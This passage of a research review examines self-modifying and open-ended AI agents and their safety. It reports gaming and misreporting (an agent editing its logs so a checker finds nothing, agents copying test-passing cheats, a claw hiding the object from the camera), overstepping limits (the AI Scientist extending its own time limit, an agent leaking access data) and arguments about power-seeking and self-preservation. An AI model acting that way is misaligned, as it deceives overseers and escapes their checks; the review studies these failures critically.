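The version without an archive is a limited test of whether weaker agents are useful as parents, because every working child replaced its parent, so the system never selected for high scores. The version that always picked the highest scorer is a better test, and it did worse than the full system on both sets of tasks. On Polyglot the gap is fairly convincing, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

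Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the public logs to check whether the edits fixed the failures that prompted them. Of 145 edits, 12 (8%) fixed the failed task that the second model had read about. The same edits fixed about 12% of the parents' other failed tasks. The difference isn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that reading about a failure helped to fix that failure in particular. The prompt asked for general improvements, but an edit that removed the cause of a failure should still usually have fixed the failed task.

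A typical edit in the SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. Rong He simulated the run assuming that edits neither help nor harm on average. Because the system tests the edited agents and favours high scorers as parents, the best agent in the median simulated run still reached 51%, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues observed. Most simulated runs ended between 37% and 65%, so a ten-point gap between two SWE-bench runs could be luck.

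The simulation shows that the edits could have been undirected, though it doesn't prove that they were. If they were, the system works much like natural selection, where mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs. Nearly all of the system's direction would then come from the benchmark.

The one clear benefit of self-editing was that agents broke themselves less often. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. The first agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the code it had to edit grew less like its own. Rong He found no evidence that better agents made better edits.

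### A perfect score without a repair

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is open-ended in how it keeps agents and chooses parents, but its benchmark is an ordinary stated objective, subject to specification gaming like any other.

Zhang and colleagues saw this when they replaced the coding score with one that rewarded agents for preventing a different fault. With long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and described the results, although it had run nothing. A checking program calculated the new score from markers in the agents' logs. One variant reached a perfect score after two edits by changing its record-keeping so that the checking program had nothing to find, but the fault was still there. Another variant partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2.

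The researchers had foreseen this general kind of failure, since they had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking program from them. Gaming was more frequent when the program wasn't hidden. Even when it was, the agents could still edit part of the evidence that the score depended on. In the main coding runs, the researchers inspected the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had stored answers to the tests.

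In a related episode, the AI Scientist, a system introduced in 2024 that runs its own machine-learning experiments, edited its code to extend its time limit when experiments took too long. Dharna and colleagues argue from 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour that language models haven't removed such failures and can make them worse. However, we can't tell from collected anecdotes how often these failures happen.

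### The successors

Later systems changed how the search picks parent agents, what information it gives them, and how much of themselves they can edit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. A mediocre agent with successful descendants can therefore be a good parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

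Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed the evidence used for each edit. An agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its failed attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree. If two failures share a cause, comparing them should narrow down where the fault is. With the same number of tests and edits, this system raised an agent's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9%. On SWE-bench, the two systems raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3% and 73.3%, respectively.

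The Polyglot result suggests that better evidence can make edits more directed. Liu and colleagues say they could afford only a few independent runs. Their agents also started with a much stronger language model than the DGM's, so most of the difference between 50% and 78% on SWE-bench does not come from the search. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, from an original study that used yet another model.

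In the DGM, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, and the agents couldn't change them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit these instructions too in *Hyperagents*. Their agents learned to keep records of past scores and notes on which changes had worked. In one test, an agent had to write a reward function that would make a simulated four-legged robot raise its body as high as possible. A DGM that people had adapted to the task often wrote functions that only made the robot stand tall, a local peak like the dead ends in the maze. The hyperagents' functions almost always made the robot jump, but the difference in scores between the two systems was not statistically significant.

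The improved procedure also helped with new work. The researchers took procedures that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, and applied them to grading mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the median accuracy was 63%, compared with zero for the original procedure. Part of this gain came from fixing the format of the answers, which had given the first agent its score of zero. When the procedure could keep changing for 200 rounds, agents that started from scratch reached 61% and those with a head start reached 64%, which isn't a significant difference. So the evidence is much stronger for faster early progress than for progress that keeps accelerating.

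| System | What the search can change | What people set |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Each agent's prompts, tools and workflow | How to diagnose failures, how to pick parents, what to archive, the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The same, and the procedure for improving agents | How to pick parents (in the main experiments), the evaluation |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents, and the evaluators that score them | A check of each new evaluator against independent evidence |

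The last of these addresses the weakness of a fixed score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that agents can exhaust a fixed benchmark, exploit a judge's biases or game the score, so its search changes the evaluators along with the agents. A new evaluator takes over only if it passes a check that doesn't depend on other evaluators. Without that check, agents and evaluators could drift together towards meaningless scores. The check is now where the objective is stated. Similarly, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent. In *Hyperagents*, agents never saw the final test tasks, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that agents could still game the score used during the search.

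### Letting a language model decide what is interesting

The DGM's formula for choosing parents includes what Zhang and colleagues call a "novelty bonus", but the bonus is based only on how many children an agent has, not on whether the agent does anything new. A system meant to favour new ideas needs some way to recognise them, and formulas do this badly. Those that measure difference can reward trivial changes, and those that measure learning can reward an agent for memorising barcodes.

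In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune proposed using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting enough for an agent to learn. A training system can produce endless learnable tasks, but most are not worth learning. People can often tell which are interesting, but they find it hard to define "interesting" and even harder to quantify it. Language models may have absorbed much of this judgement from the vast amount of human writing they were trained on. Picbreeder relied on its users to make these choices, but a model can make far more of them than people have time for.

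*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to tasks that a model invents. A language model reads a small group of related tasks from an archive and writes a new one, along with code for a simulated world in which an agent can attempt it. The system then finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile, much as a researcher checks a new idea against the literature. This check is a separate step because the whole archive is too long for the model to read while writing a task, and because judging an idea is often easier for a model than producing a good one.

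Zhang and colleagues see the DGM variant with the perfect score as support for this approach, because it shows what goes wrong when a system optimizes a number. But a judge's verdict is also a selection rule, and the judge's mistakes can spread through an archive, as false labels did in the puzzle generator ACES.

A model that judges which tasks are interesting might prefer tasks that merely sound ambitious, and the model that writes the tasks may share that preference. Researchers can detect a false claim about code by running the code, but no program can check whether a task was worth inventing. Designers who rely on the judge don't have to define "interesting", but then they have no definition to test its decisions against.

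### How cheating spreads through a group

In all these systems, a program decides which variants to keep. A group of agents can also change its behavior without one, if its members read and imitate each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, while a cheating agent made the test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In many experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually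 with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

The results below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

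The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the agents could still read the rejected code.

Some agents also began cheating without a bad example to copy. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The sentence was true and didn't permit cheating, but agents could learn from it what the automatic check rewarded.

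The copying has two plausible explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label made so much difference. A cheat also shows them a method that works where all honest attempts fail, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. Just seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from zero to 14%.

To track how cheating spread in larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings,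 the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

Warnings worked less well once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. In the smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat was still unlabelled.

Nobody had chosen this direction for the group, even though the experiment had many stated objectives. Each agent had a problem to solve and a test to pass. The instructions also stated the designer's aim plainly, but the automatic check contradicted it. Cheats spread through imitation, while the defectors in the prisoner's dilemma spread by leaving more offspring, but in both cases each success changed what the next individual encountered.

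Such groups don't always drift towards cheating. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An earlier study that Vaid cites found that another Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest success was impossible on every problem. The study is strong evidence that cheating can spread this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work. It also shows that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how much it will cheat in a team.

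### Agents that update their own memory and tools

A single agent can similarly influence its own later behaviour by storing the results of earlier work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as agents update themselves. It distinguishes changes to the language model, the memory, the tools, and the workflow that organises the agent's steps or divides work among several agents.

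*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how the problem can arise in memory and tools without an attacker. An agent stores interactions that earned good feedback and looks up similar ones when making a new decision. Suppose a customer-service agent gets its best ratings when it grants refunds. Its memory fills with interactions that ended in refunds, and it starts to grant them to people who aren't entitled to one. The problem can arise in tools when an agent writes or downloads a program for one job and reuses it for jobs that look similar. A program that deletes old files may be harmless in a test folder but disastrous in a customer's records. Researchers can measure the effect of memory by comparing how often the same model responds unsafely with and without its stored interactions.

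The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the underlying error as treating an update's success in one case as evidence that it is safe to use more widely. An agent that selects updates only for usefulness can keep some that were safe only under conditions that no longer hold. The survey presents this as a possible cause of drift and doesn't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

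How much cheating carries over seems to depend on what the agent stores. When Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, the share that cheated was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the shares were 39% and 32%.

Self-updating can also damage an agent's ordinary abilities. In another experiment, Rong He had a small language model answer 180 questions using a short set of instructions. The model then received one of its wrong answers, along with the correct one, and rewrote the instructions. About half of the 27 rewritten versions corrected the model's answer to that question, but accuracy on all 180 questions fell by an average of 19 points, from 79%. Many of the new errors were failures of form, such as running out of space before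 giving an answer, because the model had rewritten a line about length and format. More lenient scoring removed about half of the loss. In a second study, where the model couldn't edit that line, rewriting sound instructions lowered accuracy by a point or less on average.

The model also had trouble recognising a bad instruction. Rong He added a rule to write counts as words, which made the model answer "five" where the correct answer was "5". In each of 12 cases, the model saw one of these failures. In six, it concluded that it hadn't followed the rule, although following it had caused the error. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

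## Is adaptation without a stated objective safer?

Groups of agents can drift into cheating that nobody asked for. There is nevertheless a serious argument that systems without a stated objective are safer than systems that optimize one:

1. The greatest harm from AI would come from a capable system that strongly optimizes the wrong target.
2. A system without a target has nothing to over-optimize.
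3. A system without a target is therefore safer.

The standard illustration of the first premise is an imaginary superintelligent machine that takes over the planet's resources to pursue its goal of making paperclips. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that the example depends on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's ability and its goals are independent, so a brilliant machine could pursue a trivial goal. Dharna and colleagues describe a real and harmless case, in which a team at OpenAI trained a language model to raise a positive-sentiment score calculated by a second model. Weddings scored especially well, and the language model learned to steer every story the testers tried towards a wedding party.

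Pushing a score to an extreme is dangerous, but adaptation without a stated objective is safer only if other sources of harm are smaller. Ecoffet and colleagues give two examples that count against this. Cane toads did great ecological damage in Australia without solving the problem they were released to solve, and "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production. People had aims in both cases, but the damage came from animals feeding and breeding, not from anything pushing a score to an extreme.

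The second premise uses "target" ambiguously. If it means a stated objective, a system can lack one and still have a selection rule that pushes it hard in one direction, as happened when the prisoner's dilemma population moved to full defection. If it means any consistent pressure, the premise is almost true by definition, but it no longer applies to evolution, novelty search or quality-diversity algorithms, because they all select for something.

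### Reasons to expect less harm

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, namely that adaptive systems without a stated objective tend to produce varied results, push less towards extremes, and sometimes make products that are better than the selection rule.

Variety keeps the members of a population from all failing together. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares this to planting several varieties of a crop so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. But he is describing AI systems that people might need to control, and variety would also make a harmful population of them harder to remove.

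The claim about extremes fits novelty search well. Its reward for any behaviour disappears as the behaviour becomes familiar, so it doesn't pursue any one behaviour forever. However, a search that spreads over all possible behaviours will also reach the dangerous ones, which a search for one good solution might never encounter. If 1% of behaviours are dangerous and the search samples all behaviours evenly, it will find a dangerous one after about 100 tries on average.

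Ecoffet and colleagues put most weight on the agents that a search produces. Humans came to value things that selection didn't reward, and an artificial search might likewise produce agents that question their own goals. They add that this is more likely to end well if moral realism is true and some moral claims are objectively correct, because capable agents might then reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. Philosophers disagree about moral realism, and an agent could recognise a moral truth without caring about it. The possibility of a good outcome therefore justifies studying such systems but not expecting them to be safe. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations.

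### Selection pressure that nobody chose

Hendrycks argues that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection whether or not anyone intends it. Companies use many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well, which supplies variation, inheritance and selection. He expects the systems that spread most to be "selfish", by which he means that they promote their own propagation, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it will often do better, and other companies may copy it.

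*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how competition can change AI agents. Each run had 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. For 25 rounds, they answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

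In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, errors were free, but each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost 1 unit. The program replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were reworded copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral version without money, the program replaced two agents at random each round.

| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding families left at the end |
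|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

At the start, an average agent lost about 210 units per round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds, so selection was strong. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

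Accuracy collapsed even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The model calculates more reliably when it writes out its working, but writing cost money, and the surviving prompts included instructions such as "Do not write a single word". The agents couldn't have planned this, because they didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. Random rewording doesn't explain the collapse either, because accuracy rose in the neutral version, though not by a statistically significant amount.

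Pilgrim and colleagues describe the agents as evolving without a specified objective, but also liken the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. People chose the prices, so the experiment is better evidence that a price can select for something nobody wanted than that selection will arise by itself. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task. Customers who checked the sums would have stopped using these agents, though Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields people can't or don't check.

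In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Engineers make changes on purpose, foresee some of the effects, redesign whole systems at once and borrow ideas from competitors, so AI development differs greatly from evolution in the wild. They compare it to domestication, where a breeder can let very few animals reproduce and still get gentle offspring by choosing the gentlest.

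This is a good answer to the claim that competition always favours selfishness. But it protects people only from traits that the breeder notices and rejects. A customer who looks only at the bill selects for cheap agents, as in the market that charged for tokens. Hendrycks also warns that merely appearing useful could help an AI system spread.

Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models a case in between, where people decide which programs get computing power but each program determines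 what its successors are like.

Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close AI is to a dangerous kind of evolution. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, so the dispute is about how soon the danger might arise.

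### Products with goals of their own

A search without a stated objective can still produce agents with goals, as evolution produced humans. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical arguments that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any goal will tend to seek power and protect itself, because both help it achieve the goal. If these arguments are right, removing the stated objective leaves the danger in place and takes away a clue to what the agents will want. Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this reasoning depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

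Another reply is that people can later reshape what adaptation produces. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people turned wolves into dogs, and that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. These animals had evolved without any human aim, but the breeders had a clear one, tameness, and selected for it in every generation. They could also recognise a tame fox, whereas an AI agent might behave well only while being tested.

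Reshaping also has to continue for as long as the system keeps changing because, as Sheth and colleagues point out, earlier safety tests go out of date. *SEABench* (2026) gives an example of an agent that learns from feedback on one task and later reveals access information it should have kept private. An otherwise matching agent that hasn't updated itself does not reveal the information.

The evidence so far is mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that most of the models it tested picked up unsafe strategies as they accumulated memories and tools, and that safety reminders in the prompt didn't fix this. But when agents modified themselves while interacting on Moltbook, their safety didn't get worse, though that test covered only a few open-source models.

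### Calling something a failure, and seeing it coming

Engineers often define safety in terms of errors, meaning departures from what a system should do. Sheth and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't work for open-ended AI, because nobody can list the errors of a system that goes beyond its original design. They propose defining safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, even when the results are new.

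They are right that designers lose something here, but they overstate how much. The designer's aim includes avoiding harm, and people can recognise a new poison as a failure without having defined success. But designers lack a ready-made test like the hidden tests that exposed the fake compiler, and failures that do no obvious harm become harder to recognise. Sheth and colleagues warn that a system could keep producing results so complicated that people don't realise they are useless.

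Sheth and colleagues also argue that open-ended AI is unpredictable by definition. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires results that keep getting harder to foresee, and conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether future results will be safe.

However, the definition is about exact results, while safety often depends only on what kinds of results are possible. A program that composes increasingly strange melodies could be open-ended, and its next melody might be impossible to guess, but that melody couldn't be a recipe for a virus. If the program designs molecules instead, we can't rule out a dangerous result. Learnability, the other half of the definition, could also help if the system changes slowly enough for observers to keep up.

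Sheth and colleagues say that a system can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once, so people have to give up some of one to manage the risk. Drug discovery, for example, should be slow enough for careful checks, while more risk is acceptable in a computer game. This is a reasonable guide, though they don't measure the trade-off. They also list three opposing views: that too much caution would hold back the field, that current systems are too weak to do much harm, and that safety measures are futile because open-ended systems are inherently uncontrollable. The last would be a better argument for not running such systems than for running them without safeguards.

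*Position* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further, arguing that safety work on self-updating agents must come before their large-scale deployment. It also argues that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to be enough on their own.

Dharna and colleagues most directly challenge the idea that people should simply write better objectives. Developers can add automatic checks, but a system can learn to fool both those checks and human judges. In one experiment, a person watched on a screen as a system learned to handle objects with a claw. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was succeeding. Dharna and colleagues conclude that better proxies may not be the solution, partly because a fixed objective can prevent the unexpected discoveries that people want.

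Their examples are good evidence that stated objectives fail in many ways, but not that systems without them do better. The collection also includes the two archives of varied solutions that filled up with mislabelled puzzles and useless prompts. Dharna and colleagues describe the challenge as building systems that "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions", but they don't offer a replacement for objectives.

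### Specifying limits in place of a goal

A designer who doesn't want to specify a goal can specify what the system must not do, or who can interrupt it.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case where limiting the environment worked. Researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put a lot of strain on the machine. The physicists feared the machine would break and asked the researchers not to use this method again. The researchers removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and it succeeded without the strain.

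The network had a stated objective, but the same kind of limit would work with any selection rule, because it leaves the system no means of doing the forbidden thing. However, someone has to think of the limit, and the team learned that it needed this one only after the network had strained a real reactor. The system must also be unable to change the limit, unlike the AI Scientist, which edited its own time limit.

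Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search close to behaviour that people already know is safe, or running it in a simulation. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without trying one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because a search usually identifies dangerous behaviours by trying them. A crash in a simulation does no damage, but a behaviour that is safe there may be unsafe in the real world.

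A designer can set a minimal criterion, a condition that every candidate must meet to reproduce, and leave everything else unspecified. In Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley's 2017 method, mazes evolve alongside robots that try to solve them. A robot can reproduce if it solves a maze, as can any maze that a robot solves. Sheth and colleagues suggest adding safety conditions to such a criterion, but they don't report a test.

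A pass mark has one clear advantage over a score because it gives no reward for exceeding it. But candidates can still meet it in the wrong way, as Ofria's organisms did when they passed his filter by not replicating during the test. In the market that charged for tokens, agents had to avoid bankruptcy to survive, and the survivors were mostly wrong. New agents in that market were also bred from the most profitable ones, so it had a score as well as a pass mark.

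Dogs and tame foxes are the best evidence for having people choose at each step, at least for traits that people can see. Ecoffet and colleagues cite experiments in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, and suggest studying whether they also make its products safer. The main obstacle is that people can't inspect millions of candidates. Sheth and colleagues recommend a fast automatic monitor that checks everything and passes doubtful cases to slower judges. This would save time, but nobody would see a danger that the fast monitor missed.

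According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues' most important recommendation is that people keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would need measurable signs that a system has become evolvable enough to require such control.

Adaptation is easy to stop in a laboratory, where Lenski's group can discard a flask of bacteria. It is much harder to stop after release, as the cane toads showed. Hendrycks expects AI systems that run power grids or financial systems to be hard to switch off, and companies that stop using a profitable system may lose business to those that don't.

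Restarting isn't a complete remedy either, because replay experiments with bacteria often had different outcomes from the same starting point. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring this variation in advance by running a search for a while, splitting it into copies and seeing how far they diverge. That would be useful, but ruling out a rare disaster would take many copies. If each run had a 3% chance of ending badly, 100 copies would still all end well about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

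### A predictor with an objective but no goals

Bengio and colleagues take almost the opposite approach. They propose a system, called a Predictor, that has a precise training objective, and they try to prevent it from developing goals of its own. The Predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting with a prior belief and updating it correctly on all the data.

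They think ordinary language models may pick up human drives by imitating human writing, and that training on people's approval adds a reason to influence people. Their design tries to remove both causes:

1. A program labels most text as something that someone said. If a person wrote "I must not let them switch me off", the Predictor would learn that a person wrote this, and would have to explain why. It wouldn't treat the sentence as a fact or as a model for its own behaviour.
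2. Training rewards the Predictor only for matching the posterior. It never uses the effects of a released prediction as a reward, so the Predictor has nothing to gain from changing the world.
3. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how likely the release is to cause a particular harm. It withholds the answer if the release would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70.

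Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail, because such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. Suppose a disaster required 20 such errors, each with a 10% chance of happening by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰.

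Real errors may not be independent, since one false belief could affect all 20 answers. The proof doesn't require full independence, but it does assume that dangerous Predictors are rare among the possible ones and that training doesn't happen to favour them. The main open question is whether these assumptions hold for a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the program that labels text must do, but they don't provide a finished version of it.

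The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or hazards that the data don't reveal. And the Predictor can be part of a larger system that pursues goals. Bengio and colleagues want to keep any such goals in separate code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check proposed actions for harm.

A Predictor has an advantage over a system with no stated objective, because developers can say what it should do and measure some of its errors. For instance, they can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather, but not whether an open-ended search has found the "right" surprise. However, a Predictor lacks some of the appeal of open-ended search, since it doesn't search for new things unless other code makes it do so.

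The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would also be vulnerable to the kind of selection Hendrycks describes. They require that the results of using one Predictor don't influence the selection of later ones. If companies sold competing Predictors and kept developing those whose answers customers liked best, the market would favour answers that please people, even if nobody changed the training objective.
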